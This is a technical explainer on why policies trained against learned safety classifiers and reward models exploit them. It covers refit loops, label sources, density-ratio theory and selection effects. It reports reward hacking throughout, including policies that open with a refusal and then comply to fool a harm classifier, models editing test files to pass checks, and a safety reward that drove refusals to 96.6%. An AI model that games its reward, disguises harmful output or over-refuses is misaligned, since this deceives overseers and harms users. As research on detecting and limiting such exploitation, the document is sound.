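# Why learned safety discriminators are exploited by the policies they supervise

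## What is a learned safety discriminator, and why is it refitted on the policy's own outputs?

A learned safety discriminator is a classifier or other scoring model whose output serves as a reward or penalty in training a second AI model, called the policy. Toxicity classifiers, reward models for harmlessness, and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text) can all serve as discriminators. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, and means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chat model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

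Developers use scoring models because human judgement is slow and expensive, while a classifier can cheaply score every response in a training run. But the policy changes in response to the score, so a classifier that separated safe from unsafe responses well when training began may do it badly a few hundred steps later. Developers therefore often refit the classifier, meaning they train it again, or further, on data that include the policy's recent outputs.

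In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained chat models, the policies, using a harm classifier to penalise harmful responses. One policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and the classifier was Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed yes/no question with a probability. At each of 300 steps, the policy wrote 8 responses to each of 32 prompts. Jev gave every response to a harmful prompt a probability of harm, $p_{\text{harm}}$, and the response earned the reward $1 - p_{\text{harm}}$. On other prompts, the reward penalised refusals. The success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and to 15.3% in another. This is the simple version of the set-up, without refitting, because Jev stayed fixed during each run.

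### From labels to a score

A discriminator begins as ordinary supervised learning. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $D(x,y)$ for the discriminator's logit, its raw score, with high values meaning "safe". The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squashes the logit into a probability. Two losses are in common use. Binary cross-entropy takes single responses with a label each:

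$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log \sigma(D(x,y))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(D(x,y))\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples. If the discriminator gives an unsafe response a 10% probability of being safe, that response adds about 0.11 to the loss. At 90% it adds about 2.30, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

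The Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons, takes two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_w) - D(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two logits. As *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves it unchanged. A Bradley-Terry score therefore ranks the responses to one prompt but has no fixed threshold for "safe". The less harmful of two harmful responses can outscore a harmless response to another prompt.

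That may be one reason to prefer single labels for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used both kinds of training for one chat model. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 preference pairs, while the safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

### From a score to a training signal

The score must then be converted into a reward $r(x,y)$. Lee and colleagues used the probability directly. *ThinkSafe* (2026) does much the same with a guard model, a language model that classifies text by writing "safe" or "unsafe". Its reward is the probability of "safe" divided by the sum of the probabilities of both words. A cruder method gives a reward of 1 if the probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

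A chat model produces text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and no gradient passes through a random draw. Policy-gradient methods get round this. They sample some responses, look at the rewards, and then raise the probability of the responses that did well and lower that of the ones that did badly. GRPO, the algorithm in both the Jev and the DeepSeek-R1 training, decides what counts as "well" by comparison within a group. For $G$ responses to one prompt with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the group-relative advantage of response $i$ is

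$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean cancels any prompt-only constant $c(x)$, so it doesn't matter here that a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero point. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, removes information about how large the differences between rewards are. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give advantages of about +0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the fourth. Rewards of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 give the same advantages, although the differences are a tenth of the size and may be only classifier noise. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Lee and colleagues found that 92% of their harmful-prompt groups on Llama were in that state when they converted Jev's probability to 1 or 0, compared with 70–75% when they kept the probability.

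Most such training also includes a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The price can be very low. Lee and colleagues' main runs and DeepSeek-R1 both used $\beta = 0.001$. At that setting the policy can make its typical response some 22,000 times more probable than it was under the starting model (a divergence of 10) and lose only 0.01 of reward. DeepSeek-AI also replaced $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the latest policy every 400 steps in its first stage of reinforcement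 learning, which limits the speed of the drift more than its total length. In any case the penalty is blind to direction: a move towards safer responses costs as much as an equally large move towards responses that merely score well.

### Why a classifier trained once goes stale

A classifier's accuracy depends on the examples it is measured on. Suppose the chat model gives 1,000 harmful responses, 900 of them blunt and 100 disguised by an opening refusal, and the classifier catches 99% of the blunt ones and 20% of the disguised ones. It catches 911, or 91%. Training then removes mostly the responses the classifier catches. Once the mix among 1,000 harmful responses has shifted to 100 blunt and 900 disguised, the same classifier, unchanged, catches 279, or 28%.

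When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open guard model, the harmful responses that WildGuard passed with high confidence increased by the measure of one of their two outside judges. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes the general mechanism for reward models: the training data stay fixed, the policy's outputs drift away from them, and the scores become least reliable on the outputs the policy produces most often. This happens only if the policy's outputs change and the original data don't cover the new ones. A classifier with broad enough training data might not go stale, but the space of possible text is large, and nobody can check in advance whether the data are broad enough.

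Refitting is not the only way to limit exploitation. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking (high reward without the intended result) and the computation needed to retrain them. It did need learned rewards for preferences, but used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. A shorter run gives the policy less time to drift away from the outputs that the reward model scores accurately, but also less time to learn from those scores.

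### The refit loop

With refitting, the training alternates between the two models:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample several responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the current discriminator and turn the scores into rewards.
3. Compute the group-relative advantages and update the policy, with the KL penalty if there is one.
4. Collect recent policy outputs, add reference data (examples of the wanted behaviour) or older labelled examples where the method needs them, and attach labels.
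5. Train the discriminator further on this collection with binary cross-entropy or the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. Go back to step 1 with the updated pair.

Implementations differ in the order and frequency of updates. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates the discriminator before the policy, so that the policy never trains on scores that lag behind it. Some implementations update the discriminator on every batch, while others overhaul it occasionally. The loop can also make the discriminator worse. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a naive version drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance. Whether the loop helps depends largely on step 4, particularly on where the labels come from.

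### Where the new labels come from

**Provenance labels** record who produced an output. The reference responses go into the "high" class and the policy's responses into the "low" class, so nobody has to read them to label them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this scheme to train small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat without access to its internals. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the small model, paired each with the same GPT-5-Chat response, and trained the discriminator with the Bradley-Terry loss to score GPT-5-Chat's response higher. Binary cross-entropy also worked, but the resulting model scored slightly lower on quality as rated by GPT-4o (47.9 against 48.9). The paper reports that training stayed stable when the discriminator was refitted, whereas a frozen discriminator soon led to overlong responses.

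A safety version would use vetted safe responses in place of GPT-5-Chat's. Provenance labels can then correct any habit of the policy's that is absent from the reference data. If the chat model has learned to open with a refusal and then comply, and the vetted responses never do this, the next refit will lower the score of that pattern. But the labels contain no information about harm. Even a safe response is labelled "low" if the policy wrote it, and the discriminator may separate the classes by length or punctuation if that is easier. At best, such a discriminator measures how much likelier an output is to come from one source than from the other. It cannot detect harm that occurs at the same rate in the reference data and the policy's outputs. This was not a problem for Chi and colleagues, who wanted imitation, but it would be in a safety application.

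**Labels from an outside judge** address harm directly. People, or a model that the developers trust more than the discriminator, read a sample of the policy's new outputs and mark each one safe or unsafe, or say which of two is better. Online learning from human feedback usually works this way, with new preference data collected from the current policy in every round. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) interleaves reward-model and policy updates in this way, but uses a simulator instead of human raters.

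An outside judge can correct an error only if the error appears in the sample and the judge recognises it, and neither is certain. One of the Jev runs produced 76,800 responses, and two human annotators labelled 200 from the end of two such runs. Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful by the final human label. GPT-4o-mini, which Lee and colleagues had used as a second judge, caught none of the ten, and two much stronger models caught one. Refitting on those judges' labels would therefore have left nearly all of these errors in place. However, the sample is tiny, and none of the ten was labelled harmful by both annotators, so some of the judges' apparent shared errors may reflect real disagreement about what counts as harmful.

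**Self-labels** come from the old classifier's own scores, so they require no paid annotators or stronger model. In SAVE, a method by Wang and colleagues, a second output of the reward model predicts the average score for each prompt. Responses that score clearly above this average become positive examples, and those clearly below it become negative ones. The method drops responses close to the average and trains the reward model on the rest. SAVE raised average accuracy over six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while further training on old preference data reached 76.4%.

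Self-labels can sharpen distinctions that the classifier already gets roughly right, and keep its estimate of an average response current as the policy changes. They have no obvious way to reverse an error. If a disguised harmful response gets a high score, it becomes a positive example, and the refit raises its score further. Wang and colleagues' own comparisons show that the procedure is delicate. When they replaced the learned prediction with the plain average of each group's scores, accuracy fell to about 69%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave essentially no gain, which they attribute to the loss forcing the two scores apart even if both responses are equally good, so that the model learns superficial differences. Their theoretical argument that policy training supplies useful hard examples assumes that the self-labelling loss responds to the reward model's errors.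 That assumption would need to be established for the errors a policy exploits. The benchmarks also test general preferences on fixed sets of responses, so they provide little evidence about harmful outputs that a policy has found by optimisation.

### The likeness to adversarial training

Two models that train in alternation, one producing and one judging, make up a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. A generator $G$ turns random noise $Z$ into, say, an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability $P$ that an image came from the real data $Y$. In the notation of *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022), with $P$ for its discriminator, the two play

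$$\min_{G}\,\max_{P}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1-P(G(Z))\big)\big]$$

The quantity in the middle is binary cross-entropy with its sign reversed and with real-or-generated labels in place of safety labels. The discriminator increases it by telling real samples from generated ones, and the generator decreases it. In the ideal solution, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator does no better than chance.

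Chat models are even closer to adversarial imitation learning, a descendant of the GAN. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a learner to copy an expert from recorded behaviour alone, without a given reward. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and its output serves as the missing reward. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. As *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out, a GAN sends gradients back through the discriminator into the generator, whereas the imitation learner receives only a reward for confusing the discriminator and maximises it by reinforcement learning. A chat model under a safety discriminator is likewise trained by reinforcement learning on the discriminator's reward.

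Ho and Ermon also note that, without any restriction on the discriminator, the ideal learner matches the expert's behaviour exactly. But that behaviour is known only from a finite set of recordings, and an exact match to those would forbid every action that doesn't appear in them. A finite set of vetted responses has the same limit, because a safe response can be missing from it.

The analogy with a GAN fails in the most important respect, because fooling the discriminator is the aim in a GAN but a failure with a harm classifier. A GAN succeeds when nobody can tell its generated images from real ones. A response that fools a harm classifier is a harmful response with a good score, and it looks the same on the training curve as a safe response with that score. A discriminator trained on provenance labels falls between these two cases. Full resemblance to the safe reference responses would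 be welcome, but a discriminator of limited capacity may accept responses that match their tone and not their substance.

### Exploitation and the gold score

To tell the two cases apart, one needs a second measurement that plays no part in training. This is the gold score. Let $S_t$ be the policy's average discriminator score at step $t$ and $G_t$ its average gold score, both on the same scale, for instance the estimated share of safe responses. Exploitation is the growth of the gap between them:

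$$E_t = (S_t - S_0) - (G_t - G_0)$$

If the discriminator's score rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while the gold score rises from 0.55 to 0.60, the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.35, so exploitation is 0.30. The initial gap doesn't count because it is miscalibration that the policy did not cause. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the policy to outputs that maximise the stand-in reward while the true objective gets worse. Exploitation as used here also includes cases where the gold score stays the same.

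The gold score is only as accurate as the judge that supplies it. Lee and colleagues used two models that were not part of the reward as reference judges. When they checked these judges against people, they found that the judges had overstated the rate of harmful responses the classifier confidently passed by seven to nine times. Their results also show why amounts matter as well as proportions. In the main Llama run, the primary reference judge found that these confidently passed harmful responses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts, but rose as a share of the remaining harmful responses. The share rose because harmful responses overall fell by a larger proportion, so the rise alone is not a sign of exploitation.

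Whether a policy has exploited its discriminator also depends on what the gold score is meant to measure. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes rewarding a small chat model whenever the Qwen team's guard model judged both its reasoning and its answer safe. The team then measured safety with a different model to avoid inflating the result. In the mode without visible reasoning, safety by that separate measure rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, while refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. These results show no exploitation if the gold score measures only safety, but a very large gap between the reward and the gold score if answers must also be useful. A second reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals brought refusals down to 5.3%, with a safety rate of 86.5%.

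## What does a perfectly trained discriminator measure?

In the ideal case, a discriminator trained on provenance labels has unlimited data and can represent any function. Its score is then given by an exact formula that depends only on how probable a response is under the reference source and under the policy. Some of the ways a policy can earn a good score without becoming safer follow from this formula, so better training would not remove them. Others arise because real discriminators only approximate the formula.

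### The optimal score

Fix a prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the reference source gives response $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the policy gives it. Let $P(y)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ came from the reference source. (GAN papers often write $D$ for this probability, but here $D$ remains the logit.) If each source supplies half of the training examples, the response $y$ contributes to the binary cross-entropy in proportion to

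$$-\,p(y)\log P(y)\;-\;q(y)\log\big(1-P(y)\big)$$

An unrestricted discriminator can take a different value at every response, so training can minimise each of these terms separately. The derivative with respect to $P(y)$ is zero where $p(y)/P(y) = q(y)/(1-P(y))$, which gives

$$P^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}, \qquad D^*(y) = \log\frac{P^*(y)}{1-P^*(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for GANs, and *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) showed that it also holds for discrete outputs such as text. The fraction $p(y)/q(y)$ is the density ratio. If the reference source gives a response three times as often as the policy does, the discriminator assigns it a probability of 0.75 and a logit of 1.10.

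The score depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, not on how common a response is overall. A response with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ scores the same as one with $p = 0.0003$ and $q = 0.0001$. The highest-scoring response is therefore the one the policy most under-produces relative to the reference source, which may not be a typical reference response. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the policy would do best by giving that one response every time. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator ends up matching the data assumes that the discriminator returns to its optimum after every generator step and that these steps are small.

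### The pairwise version

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for the Bradley-Terry loss. It uses the same set-up as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, in which small chat models learn to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5 Chat. The small model's own responses are the "negatives", which the discriminator should score lower than the teacher's.

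Take two possible responses, $i$ and $j$, and let $d$ be the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$. Training meets this pair in two ways. Either the teacher wrote $i$ and the negative is $j$, which has probability $p_i q_j$, or the reverse, which has probability $p_j q_i$. The pair's share of the loss is

$$p_i q_j \log\big(1+e^{-d}\big) + p_j q_i \log\big(1+e^{d}\big)$$

and it is smallest where $e^d = p_i q_j / (p_j q_i)$. A single score satisfies this condition for every pair at once:

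$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

This is the same log density ratio as before, plus the prompt-only constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open and GRPO cancels.

Here $q$ is the distribution of whatever negatives the developer uses, so changing the negatives changes the reward. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two types of response, A and B. The teacher produces A 80% of the time and the current policy produces it 20% of the time, so the optimal score of A exceeds that of B by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. If the developer replaces half of the negatives with older responses in which A and B were equally common, A makes up 35% of the negatives instead of 20%, and the gap shrinks to about 2.01, although neither the teacher nor the policy has changed.

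With only two types of response, the smaller gap would not affect GRPO in its usual form, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. With three or more types, changing the negatives can widen some gaps more than others, which also changes the policy's update. Whether such pooling improves the policy has to be tested by experiment.

### From the ratio to a reward

A developer who has an estimate of the ratio can still choose which function of it to use as the reward. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) points out that this choice need not follow the loss that trained the discriminator. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compare four options for language models. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), suits tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct but not whether it is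 good in other ways. A bug fix, for instance, may pass all its tests and still rewrite the whole function for no reason. VARL multiplies the two signals:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \cdot g\big(P(\phi(y))\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for a passing answer and 0 otherwise. $P$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations, and $g$ is the function in question. The feature map $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as a story's summary instead of its full text. The discriminator trains with binary cross-entropy on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs. It trains only on outputs that pass the check, since its score doesn't matter for the rest. To keep training stable, Damani and colleagues also mixed in earlier outputs and skipped updating the discriminator when its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%.

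Write $r = p/q$ for the density ratio. With an optimal discriminator, the average of each reward over the policy's outputs corresponds to a divergence between policy and reference, of which the KL divergence is only one kind:

| Reward | As a function of $r$ | Value at $r$ = 0.01, 1 and 100 | Range | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\log r$ | −4.61, 0, 4.61 | Unbounded in both directions | Reverse KL |
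| Softplus of the logit | $\log(1+r)$ | 0.01, 0.69, 4.62 | Above 0, no upper limit | One-sided Jensen-Shannon |
| Square root of the odds | $\sqrt{r}$ | 0.1, 1, 10 | Above 0, no upper limit | Squared Hellinger |
| Probability | $r/(1+r)$ | 0.01, 0.50, 0.99 | Between 0 and 1 | Vincze-Le Cam |

The logit reward is a poor fit for VARL because it can be negative, so a correct answer that doesn't resemble the demonstrations would earn less than a wrong answer, which earns 0. The softplus and square-root rewards avoid this, but a few responses with very high ratios can dominate an update. Damani and colleagues therefore used the plain probability. On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones.

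The divergences in the table describe the average reward, but the discriminator stays fixed during a policy update, so the reward the policy follows doesn't yet reflect its own change. The divergence that the update reduces can therefore differ from the one in the table. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak et al., 2023) gives a formula for the reward that makes such an update perform gradient descent on a given divergence. For the logit and square root rewards, the formula agrees with the table. For the softplus, it gives the full Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their equal mixture, while the table's one-sided version contains only the term for $q$. For the probability reward, it gives the term for $p$ instead of the Vincze-Le Cam divergence.

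All of these divergences are smallest when the policy matches the reference exactly, so in theory the choice of divergence affects how the policy changes during training but not where it ends up. But a real policy may be unable to match the reference, and then the compromise it reaches depends on the divergence. Go and colleagues tested four divergences on a range of alignment tasks and found that none was best overall, though Jensen-Shannon often balanced meeting the target and keeping outputs diverse well.

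### Why closeness to safe examples is not safety

Every reward in the table is a function of the density ratio, so none of them can separate two responses with the same ratio. Suppose that a company collects vetted responses as reference data, that the vetting misses a few harmful ones, and that the policy has a habit of answering in an unusual but harmless style:

| Type of response | Reference | Policy | Ratio | $P^*$ |
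|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and safe | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.643 |
| Unusual but safe | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.167 |

The policy produces both unusual safe responses and harmful ones five times as often as the reference source, so the optimal discriminator penalises them equally. Training on this score would still reduce harm at first, because harmful responses are over-represented. But most of the penalty would apply to unusual safe responses, and harm would not settle below the rate in the reference data. If the policy reached 95% plain, 4.5% unusual and 0.5% harmful responses, the optimal score for a harmful response would rise to 0.667, while a plain safe one would get 0.486. The reward would then push the rate of harmful responses back up to 1%.

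A feature map $\phi$ can help here if it records only whether a response is safe or harmful. The two safe types would then merge into one, with a reference share of 0.99 and a policy share of 0.95. In the original example, every safe response would score 0.51 and every harmful one 0.167. But computing this feature requires a harm classifier, which the policy could also exploit.

One of Damani and colleagues' experiments comes close to this example. In Countdown-Code, a model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by completing a program and return the test file unchanged, but it can cheat by editing the test. About 10% of the demonstrations contained such cheating. When the test result was the only reward, more than 96% of outputs ended up cheating, even with a KL penalty. Under VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating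 became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a mark of the policy's outputs. This is consistent with the formula as long as the policy cheats more often than the demonstrations do. But the formula also implies that when the policy cheats less than 10% of the time, an optimal discriminator should reward cheating, and cheating did not return to 10%. Perhaps the policy's way of cheating differed visibly from the one in the demonstrations, or perhaps cheating had become too rare in the sampled groups for training to reinforce it. Either way, cheating fell further than the ideal theory predicts, so the result is only weak evidence that a discriminator will remove harm present in its reference data.

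Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, instead propose that the policy's outputs should not be treated as bad by definition. A robot learning a task sometimes succeeds, so they treat its attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Their loss takes the share of successes, $\eta$, as an input and corrects for the successes hidden in the mixture. In simulated robot tasks, it did much better than ordinary adversarial imitation. For a safety discriminator, the correction would stop training from lowering the score of safe responses merely because the policy wrote them. It would not resolve the tie in the example, though, because minimising the corrected loss gives $P^*(y) = \eta\, p(y)/q(y)$ as long as this is at most 1, which is again a function of the density ratio. The method also assumes that the policy's good outputs look like the reference examples,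 which is not true of an unusual safe response.

### Safety labels and the share of unsafe outputs

Labels for safety change which two groups the ratio compares. Let $h(y)$ be the probability of a response among unsafe examples, $s(y)$ its probability among safe ones, and $u$ the unsafe share of the training data. The optimal classifier's log-odds that $y$ is unsafe are

$$-D^*(y) = \log\frac{h(y)}{s(y)} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

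The minus sign is there because a high $D$ means "safe". The fraction $h(y)/s(y)$ is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the response itself points to harm. The other term is the log-odds of harm before anyone looks at the response. In the earlier example, unusual safe and harmful responses no longer tie, because $h/s$ is high only for the harmful ones.

Successful training creates a new problem by reducing the share of outputs that are unsafe. Consider a response with a likelihood ratio of 20. If 20% of outputs are unsafe, the odds that this one is unsafe are $20 \times 0.2/0.8 = 5$, a probability of 83%. If training brings the unsafe share down to 1% and the developers refit the classifier on outputs in their natural proportions, the same response, with the same likelihood ratio, has odds of $20 \times 0.01/0.99 \approx 0.2$, a probability of 17%.

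The consequences depend on the reward:

- **A fixed threshold** is the most exposed. If the reward is 1 whenever the probability of harm is below 50%, this response used to earn 0 and now earns 1. The policy can then produce more such responses at no cost until the next refit.
- **Group-relative advantages computed from logits** don't change at all. The shift adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, so it cancels.
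- **Group-relative advantages computed from probabilities** keep their order but not their spacing. For three responses with likelihood ratios of 20, 5 and 1 and a reward equal to the probability of being safe, the advantages are −1.17, −0.10 and +1.27 at an unsafe share of 20%. At 1% they are −1.38, +0.41 and +0.97, so training now encourages the middle response instead of slightly discouraging it.

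Developers can avoid the shift by keeping the two classes in constant proportion, as VARL does for its provenance labels. Otherwise, a change in batch composition changes the discriminator's output. If it is trained on eight policy outputs for every reference response, it will give a response equally likely from both sources a 1/9 probability of being a reference response, instead of 1/2. Even with constant proportions, the likelihood ratio can change if the remaining harmful outputs are mostly disguised ones, because $h(y)$ itself has changed.

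When responses are labelled by quality, preference training can also be read as estimating a divergence between the preferred and rejected ones. Earlier work showed this for several losses that train directly on preferences. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends it to training with a reward by treating above-average responses as preferred and below-average ones as rejected. Mistakes in the reward therefore carry over to the classes. If a learned reward model wrongly scores disguised harmful responses above average, they count as preferred. For their safety experiments, Haldar and colleagues add real preference data to the loss, and they report that this reduces reward hacking. Their guarantee for the combined loss assumes that a response with a higher reward is never less probable among truly preferred responses, and this assumption fails when a policy exploits a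 reward model.

### Responses that neither class contains

The formula $p/(p+q)$ is undefined where $p$ and $q$ are both zero. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, avoids the problem by assuming that both distributions are positive everywhere, because the discriminator's behaviour is otherwise undefined at points that never appear in training. Ma and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof. The assumption is nearly true in principle for language models, since a typical model gives every string of tokens some probability.

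In practice the discriminator learns from finite samples, not from the distributions themselves. Sinn and Rawat worked out the optimal discriminator for this case. For any response in the training data, the best value of $P$ is the fraction of its occurrences that are in the reference samples. For every other response, any value is equally good.

For text, the training samples leave the best discriminator's score undetermined on almost all possible responses. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the best fit to the samples is 1 on each reference response, 0 on each policy response, and any value elsewhere. Ma and colleagues had 192,014 teacher responses, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of only 20 tokens. The score for a new policy response therefore depends on how the network generalises from similar examples, which the loss doesn't measure. That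 generalisation may well be good, since classifiers can work on new text. But when the policy moves to a kind of response that neither class contained, the training data doesn't ensure that the score is right.

### The density chasm

Estimates can also be poor on responses that one of the two classes does contain. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers estimate the density ratio poorly when the two distributions are very different, even if they classify almost perfectly. This problem, which they call the density-chasm problem, appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. At 20 nats, a typical sample from one distribution is around 500 million times more probable under that distribution than under the other.

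This happens because the classification loss becomes almost insensitive to the ratio once the classes are easy to tell apart. A policy response with a logit of −10 adds about 0.00005 to the loss, and one with a logit of −20 adds about 0.000000002. The ratios implied by these logits differ by a factor of 22,000, but the difference in loss is too small to have much effect on training. A discriminator can therefore label every response in a group correctly as the policy's and still rank them more or less arbitrarily, and group-relative advantages are computed from exactly these differences between responses. If the reward is a probability instead of a logit, the scores also crowd together near 0, which weakens the useful signal.

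Rhodes and colleagues showed that a shortage of data is enough to cause the problem. In their simplest test, both distributions were bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. The model had the right form and one adjustable parameter, whose values they searched directly. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting value was still far from the true one, and increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

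Their remedy is to divide the problem into easier ones. They construct intermediate distributions $m_1, \dots, m_K$ between $p$ and $q$, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{p}{m_1}\times\frac{m_1}{m_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{m_K}{q}$$

Each pair is hard to tell apart, so the loss remains sensitive to the ratio. In the bell-curve test, this "telescoping" method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) addresses the same problem with multinomial logistic regression, which uses one classifier for several distributions at once.

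The gap between two chat models could easily be wide enough to count as a chasm. The KL divergence between them adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.04 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 500 tokens. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs with standard adversarial distillation, the discriminator picked out the teacher's response in about 89% of comparisons with new policy responses. That accuracy is only a lower bound on how separable the two sources are, and a stronger discriminator might separate them completely.

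Telescoping has no obvious equivalent for text. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues formed the intermediate examples by taking some components from one sample and the rest from another. This worked for grids of handwritten characters, but half of one chat response joined to half of another would often be incoherent, and a classifier could detect the join. Saved versions of the policy from different stages of training might be more natural intermediates, provided that they lie between the current policy and the reference source.

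### The flat signal at equilibrium

At the opposite extreme, the policy matches the reference distribution exactly. Then $p = q$, the ratio is 1 for every response, and the optimal discriminator always returns a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 0. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the discriminator from adversarial imitation unsuitable as a reward function on its own. A developer who reached this point could not keep the discriminator as a safety filter, because it would give every response the same score.

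Training stops by itself when all scores are exactly equal. But real scores contain some noise, and GRPO can turn it into full-sized advantages when it divides by the standard deviation. A policy close to the reference may then keep moving in meaningless directions. Damani and colleagues avoided this amplification by leaving out the division.

Fu and colleagues get round the flat signal by using the policy's own probabilities, which are known. Their discriminator has the form

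$$P(y) = \frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)} + q(y)}$$

Only $f$ is learned, and at the optimum $f(y) = \log p(y)$, so it still varies between responses when the policy has matched the reference. A version that scored whole sequences of actions learned very poorly because its estimates were too noisy, so the final version scores single actions, which for a chat model would mean single tokens. Even a perfect $f$ would measure only how typical a response is of the reference source. In the earlier example, it would rank unusual safe responses above harmful ones, but only because the safe ones are more common in the reference data. If a harmful response were more common there than a safe one, $f$ would rank the harmful one higher.

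## How does a policy come to exploit a discriminator's errors?

A discriminator's errors do little damage while the policy's outputs stay the same, because the responses the discriminator overrates roughly balance the ones it underrates. Training upsets this balance by making high-scoring responses more common, whether they score high because they are good or because the discriminator overrates them.

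### Selection picks out errors

The effect appears even without training, in best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a response's score is $X+Z$, where its true quality $X$ and the discriminator's error $Z$ are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the top score averages about $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this on average. The error therefore averages about 1.77 in the selected response, compared with zero across all responses.

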